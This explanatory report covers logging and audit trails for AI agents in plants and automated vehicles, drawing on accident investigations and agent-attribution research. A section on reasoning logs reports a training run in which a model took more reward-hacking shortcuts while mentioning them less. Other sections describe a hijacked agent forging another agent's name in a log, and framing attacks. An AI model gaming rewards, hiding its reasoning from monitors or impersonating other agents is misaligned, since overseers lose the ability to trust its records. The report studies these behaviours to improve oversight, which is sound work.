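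The telephone calls show why staff restarted the line despite the alarms. The control data alone could not show whether they had missed the alarms, ignored them or misinterpreted them. They had misinterpreted them, and each new shift adopted the same theory. At Monaca, too, an expected event offered a harmless explanation for an alarm. If an AI agent had restarted Line 6B, its log would need to record its diagnosis, the other explanations it considered, any advice it received from people, and whether it carried the earlier diagnosis from one run to the next without testing it.

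Alarm records also need to show how busy the operators were. The CSB listed "alarm flood", in which alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them, as a safety issue in its investigation of the fatal 2022 fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. To interpret an unanswered alarm, an investigator needs to know whether it was the only one on the screen or one of several hundred. That requires a complete alarm history, not just a record of the alarm that turned out to matter.

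The NTSB found causes and recommended changes, and other agencies imposed the penalties. The federal pipeline regulator fined Enbridge $3.7 million in 2012. In 2016 the company agreed to a settlement of about $177 million with the US government, which also covered a second spill, in Illinois. The settlement included $62 million in civil penalties, $61 million of it for the Michigan spill. Most of the rest was for measures to prevent further spills, including better leak detection.

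### What left the Deepwater Horizon before it sank

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died and 17 were injured, according to CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The rig burned for two days and sank with any records that existed only on board.

One important set of records was already on land because Sperry-Sun, a unit of the service company Halliburton, measured pressures and flows on the rig and sent the readings ashore during drilling. The transmission stopped at about the time of the explosion, so investigators had a record of the well's behaviour up to nearly the last minute. The U.S. Coast Guard's *DWH Macondo* page lists the bodies that examined the disaster, including a joint panel whose findings covered how the crew detected and responded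 to trouble in the well.

The presidential commission on the spill used the surviving data to find a warning that the crew had missed. Between 21:01 and 21:08, pressure in the drill pipe rose by about 100 pounds per square inch while the pumps ran at a constant rate. The crew were replacing heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, which should have made the pressure fall. The rise indicated that oil and gas were entering the well, about 40 minutes before the first explosion.

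Hashes could not have replaced the readings themselves. If equipment can burn, flood or sink, its owner needs to send a full copy of the data somewhere else quickly. A daily upload would have missed the readings from the rig's last hours.

Having a copy of the readings ashore did not help the crew. People in Houston could have watched them, but nobody there was assigned to look for signs of a blowout that evening.

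The data also do not show the crew's reasoning. Earlier that evening, the crew had tested whether the well was sealed by lowering the pressure inside it. The drill pipe showed 1,400 pounds per square inch, a reading known to within a few pounds, when it should have shown none. The people in charge still accepted the test as a success. Surviving witnesses recalled someone attributing the reading to a "bladder effect", an explanation that the commission's experts rejected. Several of those involved in the decision died in the explosion, so the reason for it has to be drawn from survivors' accounts, which differ.

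The criminal cases were separate from the safety investigations. BP, which owned most of the well, pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other charges and agreed to pay $4 billion. Halliburton pleaded guilty in 2013 to destroying evidence. After the accident, it had run computer simulations to compare the six centralisers BP had used, devices that keep a pipe in the middle of the well, with the 21 Halliburton had recommended. The simulations showed little difference, which was unwelcome given Halliburton's recommendation, and staff deleted the results on a manager's instructions. Halliburton was fined $200,000, the legal maximum.

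The company whose live data survived the loss of the rig also destroyed records that had never been near it. Sending a log off site protects it against fire and water, but the company can still destroy it unless someone else holds the copy.

### Audit trails in drug factories

The drug industry has had to deal with dishonest or careless record-keeping for longer than most industries, because a patient can't tell from a tablet whether anyone tested the batch. In this industry, an audit trail is an automatic history of changes to a record. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the main US rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, which dates from 1997.

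Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. A change must not hide the earlier information, so if an analyst corrects 97.2 to 99.1, both numbers must remain readable. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record it describes, and FDA inspectors may read and copy it. Each electronic signature must belong to only one person.

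The rule is stricter than Article 12 of the European AI Act in most of these respects. It covers the point in the ammonia example where the calibration note changed from "two days overdue" to "in order", and it gives an inspector the right to see both versions. But it would be inadequate for an AI agent in two ways.

Part 11 refers to "operator entries and actions", but an agent that changes a dryer's temperature 50 times during a batch is not obviously an operator, and a company could argue that the agent's decisions are ordinary process data. The rule also covers who changed what and when, but not why. Under the EU's equivalent, Annex 11 to its guide to good manufacturing practice, companies should also document the reason for a change or deletion. A person can type "wrong sample weight" into a box, but for an agent, somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as a reason and where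 it comes from.

The FDA also softened its approach in 2003, when it announced that it would not normally take action over a breach of Part 11's audit-trail clause alone. Other manufacturing rules still require complete data and control over who can change it, and inspectors rely mainly on those rules when they find a problem.

FDA warning letters describe how audit trails fail in practice. A warning letter is a formal notice that the FDA has found violations and may take further action. It is closer to enforcement than anything the CSB publishes, but it is not a fine or a court verdict. In December 2015 the FDA wrote to the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Hisun Pharmaceutical about manipulated test data on several laboratory instruments. The problems included an audit trail that somebody had switched off. In a 2013 letter to the Indian company RPG Life Sciences, the FDA objected that all employees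 used the same username and password for the computers that ran its testing instruments, and that nobody documented changes to the software or the data.

The first case is a reason to log changes to the recorder's own settings. Turning off an audit trail should create an entry that the person turning it off cannot remove, preferably on another machine. The second case shows the shared-login problem in a real factory, where even a complete, unaltered audit trail could have failed to identify anyone.

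These rules work partly because people review the audit trails. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity recommends that companies review the audit trail for critical data along with the record itself before they approve a batch. Few plants would review a year of an agent's routine decisions, but they could require a person to check, before the product leaves the site, every entry where the agent crossed a limit, lost a sensor signal or had a proposal refused.

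### Investigations with an AI agent's log

None of these investigations used an AI agent's log, because people made the decisions. It is unclear whether any other industrial investigation has used one. Companies investigate many faults themselves and publish nothing, so it could have happened already without anyone outside the plant knowing.

In the closest documented comparison, which comes from research, Joo and Kim checked their agents' messages against the safety layer's record at the Korean test plant. An accident investigator would need to do the same. At Monaca, this would mean comparing the agent's account of the valves with their measured positions, since the account may be wrong.

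The investigator would also have to secure the evidence early. The CSB took 15 months to publish its report on Monaca, the NTSB took almost two years over Enbridge, and the CSB's 2016 report on Macondo came six years after the explosion. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have expired long before any of these investigations ended.

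## What have recorders in automated vehicles shown?

People controlled the equipment in those industrial accidents, but on public roads learned systems already steer and brake cars. Some countries require the most automated cars to carry a recorder. Disputes over these cars provide the closest real experience of using an AI system's own record after physical harm.

Regulators want recorders partly because they can't fully test an automated car before it goes on sale. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines the European Union's 2022 approval rules for automated driving. The rules limit the conditions in which a car may drive itself and require tests of its overall behaviour in set scenarios, but they leave much of the checking until the car is on the road. Eriksson describes this as an experiment with the public as its subjects.

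### Crash recorders and automated-driving recorders

Many cars contain an event data recorder, a conventional device that saves a few seconds of data on speed, braking and similar quantities around a collision. UN Regulation 160 excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, the driver's details, and the date and time from this data, so investigators have to link the data to a particular crash by other means.

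Crash recorders may also keep no record when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a report for the British government, explains that these recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the air bags.

The second device, the data storage system for automated driving, logs whether the software or a person was driving and when control passed between them. Chen and Hynd point out that this record can settle who is legally liable. In Great Britain, if the automated system was driving, the company authorised to put it on the road would be liable rather than the person in the seat.

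According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the UN working party that developed the recorder's rules agreed that its main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control. Others could use the data to decide liability, but this was not the goal. The purpose affects the design, because a gap in the data that hardly changes a safety statistic can decide a lawsuit.

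### What UN Regulation 157 records

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the recorder to log these events:

| Type of event | What the recorder must log |
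|---|---|
| Switching on and off | Activation; deactivation by the driver, through the off switch, steering, accelerator or brake |
| Request for the driver to take over | The request and its cause: a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as roadworks, an absent, unbelted or unresponsive driver, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
| Limits on the driver | Any reduction or suppression of the driver's input |
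| Emergencies | Start and end of an emergency manoeuvre; start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, the automatic procedure for when a driver fails to take over or something serious breaks |
| Collisions | A detected collision; a signal that triggers the crash recorder |
| Failures | Severe failures of the driving system or the vehicle |
| Lane changes | Start, end and abandonment of a lane change; start and end of an intentional lane crossing |

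The recorder generally needs to keep records of completed lane changes and crossings only if they occurred in the 30 seconds before an emergency, a collision or a similar event.

Each entry records the event, its cause where the rules list one, the date, and the time to the nearest second. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version installed at that moment. The clock may be wrong by up to one second. A car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in that time, so someone comparing the log with a roadside camera could place a handover well before or after where it happened. The order of events is more reliable, because entries with the same time stamp must show which came first.

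When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The Regulation sets no fixed capacity, but a footnote equates 2,500 time stamps with six months of use, or about 14 a day. The data must survive a crash as severe as those in the standard tests and remain readable if the car loses its main power. Anyone with lawful access can read them through the car's standard diagnostic port. Protection against manipulation, including deletion, must be "adequate". Like the EU's machinery rules, the Regulation does not require hashes or a copy outside the owner's control.

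None of these entries describes what the car perceived. If it brakes for a shadow, the log will contain the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre but not the shadow. The logs required by Regulation 157 are therefore a good way to establish who was driving, but they explain little about why the car acted as it did.

### What the newer rules add

On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European car-parts suppliers' association CLEPA, estimates late 2026 or early 2027. The rules consist of UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, a parallel text written for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers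 certify their own vehicles. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the United States will almost certainly not copy the parallel text into national law.

Manufacturers will have to monitor their vehicles' performance after sale and report on it, and the vehicles must store safety-relevant data for oversight (UN News (2026)). The recorder also becomes much more informative. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two layers of data. The first is a list of time-stamped events, much like the one in Regulation 157, but it now also includes the car leaving the conditions it was designed for. The second is a series of measurements of the car's motion, along with information from its sensors, recorded around a trigger such as a collision.

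Two proposals made during drafting would help explain perception errors. The working group on recorders agreed to make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also proposed wording on "detected objects" (GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026)). With both kinds of data, an investigator could compare what was in front of the camera with what the software detected. Experts changed the data-recording specifications again shortly before the vote (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)), so it is unclear whether either proposal survived in its original form.

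The new rules also require the data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether they are stored in the car or elsewhere, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Sidley adds that manufacturers must supply the information needed to interpret the data. If only the manufacturer could decode a file, everyone else would have to rely on its account of the contents.

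China's mandatory recorder standard, GB 44497-2024, has applied since 1 January 2026. IGARR's *China* (2023), a summary of the draft, says it covers vehicles at Level 3 and above, which can drive themselves in some conditions, though a person may have to take over. The consultation draft, *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, sets requirements for two types of recorder, including how they store data, how others can read them and how they withstand a crash.

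The unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes the law developing around recorders in China. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that lets courts demand "true and complete" event data from manufacturers, sellers and operators when they need it to find the cause of a crash. A draft traffic law, not yet passed in November 2026, would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible when a car breaks traffic rules while driving itself, unless the company can prove that the automated system was not to blame. If the draft passes, a missing record will usually count against the manufacturer, much as a missing hour of emissions data costs an American power plant money.

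### Benavides v. Tesla: data that turned up years later

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured. Autopilot relies on learned models to interpret camera images, but it is legally driver assistance, so Regulation 157 would not have required a recorder in this car, even in a country that applies the regulation.

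The car had nonetheless made a detailed record. According to the plaintiffs' account in The Washington Post (2025), it put video and other sensor data into a file, sent the file to Tesla within minutes of the crash, and then deleted its own copy. A police investigator later took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said the data were corrupted. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the file. In 2024 a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's chips and found traces of the upload.

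At trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had hidden or lost key evidence. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Trust in the company came up repeatedly, including in closing arguments (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*).

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors did not have to explain the punitive award, so it is unknown how much of it reflected the missing data and how much reflected Tesla's marketing of Autopilot.

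In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026)). The Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) both asked the appeals court to throw out the award. Florida's attorney general wants the court to find for Tesla, order a new trial, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would leave punitive damages of about $128 million, based on the figures above.

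A log of who was driving would have helped Tesla more than the plaintiffs, because McGee had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla made this central to its defence. The recovered file let the plaintiffs argue about what the car's software had detected on the road ahead and failed to act on.

The anchoring described earlier would have shortened the dispute over whether the file existed. If an outside party had received the file's hash on the night of the crash, Tesla could not have claimed for long that there was nothing to find. But having the hash doesn't give anyone access to the file. If the only full copy is on the company's server, the other side still needs a court order or some luck in recovering the data.

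### Cruise: complete footage, incomplete reports

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had video of the whole sequence, and its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They met several regulators that day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in these meetings but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that it had seen the footage only up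 to the car's first stop, and it suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

The written reports are easier to judge, because the text is fixed. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, described the collision and left out the dragging. Three authorities imposed penalties:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
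| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, with extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

In the third case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The fines total about $2.1 million, a small penalty compared with the loss of the permits. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

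Nothing in the public findings indicates that anyone altered the footage. It would have passed every test for tampering, and regulators would still have been misled, because they relied on a summary from Cruise, which held the recording. That summary left out the worst part of what the recording showed. In the Berkshire case, by contrast, staff falsified the measurement itself.

The engineering firm Exponent, also working for Cruise, explained why the car had moved again. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision and did not recognise that a person was underneath, although a side camera had captured her legs. The car then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a side collision.

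If the car had carried only a recorder of the Regulation 157 type, the log would have contained a detected collision followed by a minimum risk manoeuvre, which looks like correct operation. Exponent could find the mistake only because Cruise had kept the images and the software's interpretation of them.

Regulators may also hold an explanation that nobody else can read. Popa (2026) writes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports on two fatal American crashes in which its cars were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on.

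### Which vehicle rules would suit a plant?

The entries for changes of control would work well in a plant's log. They could record when an agent took over, when an operator overrode it, and when conventional control resumed, each with a cause and a software version. Regulation 157 also requires the recorder to be able to signal to the driving system that it is working. A plant could require that signal before letting the agent take control.

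The newer rules on retrieval may be even more useful in industry, where the log may be stored in the vendor's data centre in a format that only the vendor understands. With a public interface standard and a duty to explain the data, an inspector would not have to rely on the company under investigation.

However, it is harder to say who was in control in a plant, where an agent, a safety limit and a local controller can all shape the same command. Even in McGee's car, the software was steering while the driver pressed the accelerator. A log that recorded only whether the AI was on would omit most of this detail.

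The storage rule would be useless for logging every decision. At one decision every 30 seconds, a memory of 2,500 entries would start overwriting itself in less than 21 hours. If the plant logged only changes of control, the same memory could last for years, but it would contain none of the decisions made between those changes.

Recording only around a trigger is an even worse fit. In *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), SAE International, the engineering society behind many vehicle standards, recommended saving five seconds before an event, arguing that no facts showed a longer recording would change any crash analysis. NHTSA has since ordered 20 seconds for future crash recorders. Both recordings would capture the cause only if it occurred just before the harm.

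Even for vehicles, it is hard to choose which events should trigger a recorder to save data. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), two industry associations argue that sudden braking by a lorry is an unreliable sign of a crash, and too sensitive a trigger if the recorder has to keep its data for months. A plant can avoid having to choose triggers by recording everything.

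Pollution can also build up without any event to trigger a recording. The hypothetical power plant has 2.4 ppm of nitrogen oxides in the stack and a limit of 5 ppm. Suppose the agent cuts the ammonia flow by 0.1 kg/h every week to save money, and nothing else changes. After 26 weeks the flow is 2.6 kg/h lower and the stack is at about 4.3 ppm. The plant now emits 78% more nitrogen oxides than at the start, yet it has never exceeded its hourly limit, and no single cut looks alarming. A recorder triggered only by violations would have recorded nothing. To find out why the pollution rose, an investigator would need records of all 26 cuts and the agent's prediction for each. Under a six-month retention rule, the first of those records would be about to be deleted.

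## Can a log show why the AI acted and who is responsible?

Even a complete and unaltered log of the ammonia violation would not settle every question. An investigator might make three claims, and each needs different evidence. The first is that the control system ordered a flow of 27 kg/h at 13:55, which a genuine log entry is enough to prove. The second is that the agent cut the flow because the analyser read too low. To prove this, the investigator must show that the agent would have decided differently with a correct reading. The third is that the company is to blame because it let the calibration lapse, which requires showing that the company broke a rule and that calibrating on time would have corrected the analyser. The log records the missed date, but it can't show whether the calibration would have corrected the analyser, because it never took place.

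### Did the named agent really send the command?

A log that names the wrong agent will also mislead people about cause and blame. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested for this problem in a system they had built for clinical research, where several language-model agents might share a study. Each agent ran in its own isolated compartment, and every message went through a relay that checked whether the sender was allowed to send it and logged it. After the system had passed all its own tests, the researchers let a script take over one agent and try to abuse its position in twelve ways, 100 times each.

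The isolation kept the hijacked agent from getting around the relay. But the relay took the sender's name from the message, so when the hijacked agent sent 100 messages under another agent's name, all 100 were logged under that name. An investigator using this log would have examined the wrong agent. The log also had no record of the hijacked agent reading other agents' messages.

In a second version, the relay identified each sender by a secret credential and also restricted who could read what. This version blocked all 1,200 attempts and logged the impersonations under the hijacked agent's real identity. The changes added about a quarter of a millisecond per message. The test was small, with two agents on one computer and no language model, so it shows what a hijacked agent could do but not how often one would do it. Still, a hash chain would have preserved the false names logged in the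 first version. Giving an AI agent its own identity, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend for plants, is of little use if the agent can write a different name in its messages.

Sometimes the agents' names are missing, for instance because somebody copied the agents' output into a report without the log. Nian and colleagues describe a way to recover some of these names. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words, and the method slightly biases these choices using a secret key for each agent. An auditor who holds the keys can later search the text for each agent's pattern. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, the figure fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods.

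A method that is wrong three times out of four may suggest where to look, but it can't support an accusation. Nian and colleagues accept that it can't replace logging, because it can't check whether an action followed the rules or repair an altered record. It also has to be in place before the agents write anything. In a plant, it might help trace messages between agents, but a command such as "27.0" involves too few choices to hide a pattern in.

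### Running the decision again

Replay means running the same system again on the logged inputs to see whether it makes the same decision. If it does, the log probably contains what the decision depended on, and the investigator can then change one input at a time to look for the cause.

At the ammonia plant, the agent read 20.0 ppm before the catalyst and proposed cutting the flow from 30 to 25.0 kg/h, predicting 2.0 ppm in the stack. The exhaust actually contained about 24 ppm. The investigator can test whether the false reading explains the cut by replaying the decision with 24.0 in place of 20.0. If the agent is aiming for 2.0 ppm, it should now propose (24.0 − 2.0) ÷ 0.72, or about 30.6 kg/h, slightly more than the original flow. The false reading would then explain the cut. If the agent still proposes 25, the explanation must lie in the model or in another input.

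Replay tests only the decision. To find out whether the stack would have stayed within its limit, the investigator also needs a model of the plant. In this example the model is one line of arithmetic, but a refinery would need a simulator, and the company could dispute its accuracy. Replay also shows only the effects of the changes somebody thinks to try. For an agent with 50 inputs, like the cooling agent of Luo and colleagues, an investigator could vary each input alone or any of 1,225 pairs.

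It is hard to replay an AI's decision exactly. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed system for tracing responsibility among AI agents, requires a frozen copy of the model, software that always produces the same output from the same input, and fixed random seeds. Even then, Du and Chen had to rerun decisions one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, but (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001. A server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order, and a tiny difference can change which word a language model picks and eventually what it decides.

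Many plants could not meet these conditions. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the plant operator can't control what else those servers are doing, and the vendor may update or withdraw the model. A replay is impossible without an archived copy of the version that made the decision. If the random seed wasn't logged, the replay only produces a new random sample from the model's possible outputs.

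For hosted models, Du and Chen instead repeat the replay many times, estimate how much the risk falls when they remove a suspected cause, and report how closely the replays follow the original course of events. If the ammonia agent cut the flow in 92 of 100 replays with the false reading and in 8 of 100 with the correct one, that would be strong evidence that the false reading made a cut much more likely, although it wouldn't prove that the reading changed the decision that afternoon. If the figures were 55 and 45, the difference could easily be due to chance, because its margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

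### Should the log keep the model's written reasoning?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they act, and these steps seem like the obvious place to look for their reasons. The neural networks that run cooling plants don't write such steps, so the question of whether the steps explain an action arises only for agents built on language models.

Recent international guidance on AI agents advises developers to log this reasoning, including how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. There is a good case for this, since the reasoning could reveal a mistaken belief, as the recorded telephone calls did after the Michigan oil spill. The agent also writes it before anyone knows the outcome, so it isn't an excuse made up after an accident. A log of only the proposed action would omit the plans the agent considered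 and dropped.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning text out of their recorder. They argue that it varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that some providers may forbid customers to log it. These are practical difficulties more than reasons to omit the text, since a plant can store it in any format, encrypt it, and negotiate the right to keep it before signing the contract. A more serious objection, which they do not raise, is that the text may not reflect what caused the decision.

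Google has published some of the best evidence on this. During training, a model can find shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task, a problem called reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

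| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model wrote less about shortcuts while apparently taking more of them. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 went unmentioned, and by the end there were 126, of which 46 went unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often throughout, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released.

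At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. An admission in the text is therefore useful evidence, but the lack of one shows very little. If the ammonia agent had written that the analyser was overdue for calibration but that it would use the reading anyway, an investigator should take that seriously. If it had written nothing about calibration, the investigator could not conclude that the overdue date did not affect its decision.

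The result also suggests that a vendor that retrains its agent to stop it writing embarrassing sentences may get a cleaner log without improving the agent's behaviour. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Other developments could make the text even less informative. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for this did not yet exist. A model with that ability could leave out something it had used. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step thinking. The more a model works out without writing it down, the less of the decision its text can cover. The false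 reports from Joo and Kim's agents at the Korean test plant show that an agent's text can be wrong even about simple facts.

On balance, a plant should keep the reasoning, labelled as the model's own account, and use it to decide what to replay. If the agent wrote that it cut the ammonia because little nitrogen oxide was reaching the catalyst, the investigator can change the nitrogen oxide reading first instead of testing every pair of inputs.

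### How Audita grades responsibility

Replaying one agent is not enough when several agents, controllers and people act on the same equipment. Du and Chen designed Audita for this situation, mainly for fleets of factory and warehouse robots. Every message between participants includes its author's name and signature, its content, references to the earlier messages it is based on, and its intended effect. An agent's order to reduce the ammonia flow would include references to the analyser's reading and the shift manager's target, with a flow of 27 kg/h as the intended effect.

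Du and Chen treat an agent's citation of an earlier message as an admission that the earlier message led to the new one. If the earlier message is missing from the record, the citation exposes the gap. But an agent could omit a citation, just as it could omit something from its written reasoning, and the analysis might then miss the message that influenced the agent.

After an accident, someone defines the harm as a true-or-false condition, such as "the stack averaged more than 5 ppm between 14:00 and 15:00". Audita traces the citations back from the harm and checks whether each command had its intended effect. If an agent ordered a valve to open but a lock kept it shut, Audita rules out that command as a cause, however reckless it was. The ammonia command is harder to classify because its author committed to 27 kg/h and the plant received 24 kg/h.

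For the commands that remain, Audita looks for the smallest set that would have to change to avert the harm. It sometimes has to hold other conditions fixed as they actually were while it makes the change. The grade is

responsibility = 1 ÷ (number of causes in the set + number of conditions held fixed)

Suppose a wastewater plant has two bypass valves, either of which can release enough untreated water to violate the plant's permit. Agent A opens one and agent B opens the other. Either command alone would have caused the violation, so an investigator who asked only whether it would have happened without each agent would clear both. Preventing the violation requires removing both commands, so the set contains two causes and no conditions held fixed. Each agent's responsibility is 1 ÷ (2 + 0), or one half.

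The table applies the same formula to other arrangements:

| Situation | Causes that must change | Conditions held fixed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both commands were needed | Either one | None | 1 each |
| Either command was enough | Both | None | 1/2 each |
| Any of three commands was enough | All three | None | 1/3 each |
| A opened the valve, and a backup would have done so otherwise | A's command | One: the backup stays inactive | 1/2 for A |

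The ammonia violation resembles the first row. The agent would have had no reason to cut the flow if the analyser had read correctly, and the stack would have averaged a legal 4.6 ppm if the valve had moved freely. Both faults were necessary for the violation, so each would get a grade of 1, and neither the people responsible for the analyser nor those responsible for the valve could clear themselves by blaming the other.

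A court could not use these grades to divide a fine, because they are not shares of the blame and need not add up to one. The third row also shows that each additional wrongdoer lowers the grade of all the others, and a regulator would be unlikely to want a penalty to work that way.

Audita reports a cause only after replaying the events without that cause and checking that the risk of harm falls by at least a preset amount. It then assesses fault separately by checking which duties each participant had and whether the participant broke them. A supervisor who should have sent a stop command and didn't can be responsible for the omission. If an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome, Audita holds it responsible for the breach but not for the harm.

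This separation also protects innocent participants from being framed. A dishonest participant with a valid key could program its agent to do harm only when a certain message from another agent is present. That message then becomes a real cause of the harm, though its sender did nothing wrong. Du and Chen simulated such attacks in 600 incidents. The victim got the full causal grade of 1 every time, but Audita never found it at fault because it had broken no duty.

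### How well it worked in tests

Du and Chen built a simulated factory whose accidents follow patterns in 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita graded responsibility correctly in every pattern. The usual alternative, in which a language model reads the log and names a culprit, did much worse when responsibility was shared or nobody was at fault. In 300 accidents without a culprit, Audita never named one, while the language models named one every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none".

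Two other results help show what a log should contain. Some pairs of accidents had identical command records and differed only in whether the second command had physically taken effect. No method that read only the text could tell them apart, which is another reason to record how the equipment responded. In 74 accidents, a robot hit a worker because nobody had sent the required stop command. Audita attributed the accident to the omission each time, while the judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the researchers listed the participant that should have sent the command as a possible culprit.

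The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the correct answers rest on the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. A regulator with a different theory might judge the same accident differently. The tests with real language models, in which a team of agents solved school mathematics problems, are more informative about messy failures. Audita's error in these tests was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge and 0.223 for the best existing method (0 would be perfect). But on the smallest of the three models tested, the existing method did better, with an error of 0.041 against Audita's 0.111.

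The mathematics tests also unexpectedly showed that two agents shared responsibility in 138 of 145 failures. One agent made a mistake, and another that was supposed to combine the answers properly failed to stop it. Investigators who look for a single culprit would miss one of the two. In a plant, the equivalent of the second agent might be a safety layer that should have rejected a bad setpoint.

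When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, the forgeries framed an innocent participant in all 450 trials. Forged entries did not change the verdict from the signed log. Deleting entries made the grades less precise, so Audita reported a range instead of a single number, and the range always included the correct grade.

Audita lost most of its advantage without replay. On 184 recorded failures that could not be rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the language-model judges. A plant that keeps its logs but not its old models would therefore gain little from this method.

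Computing time is less of an obstacle for an accident investigation than for a live system. The time doubles with each additional command that might be a cause, and is about a second for eight commands. At that rate, 20 commands would take a little over an hour, but 30 would take about seven weeks.

### Influence that never enters the log

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: the system can be replayed exactly, nobody steals a signing key, and all influence between participants passes through the recorded channel. The last is the hardest to satisfy in a plant, where machines constantly affect one another through shared equipment. If one agent draws more steam for a distillation column, the pressure may drop at a heater run by another agent, although neither has sent the other a message. People also phone each other and adjust equipment by hand.

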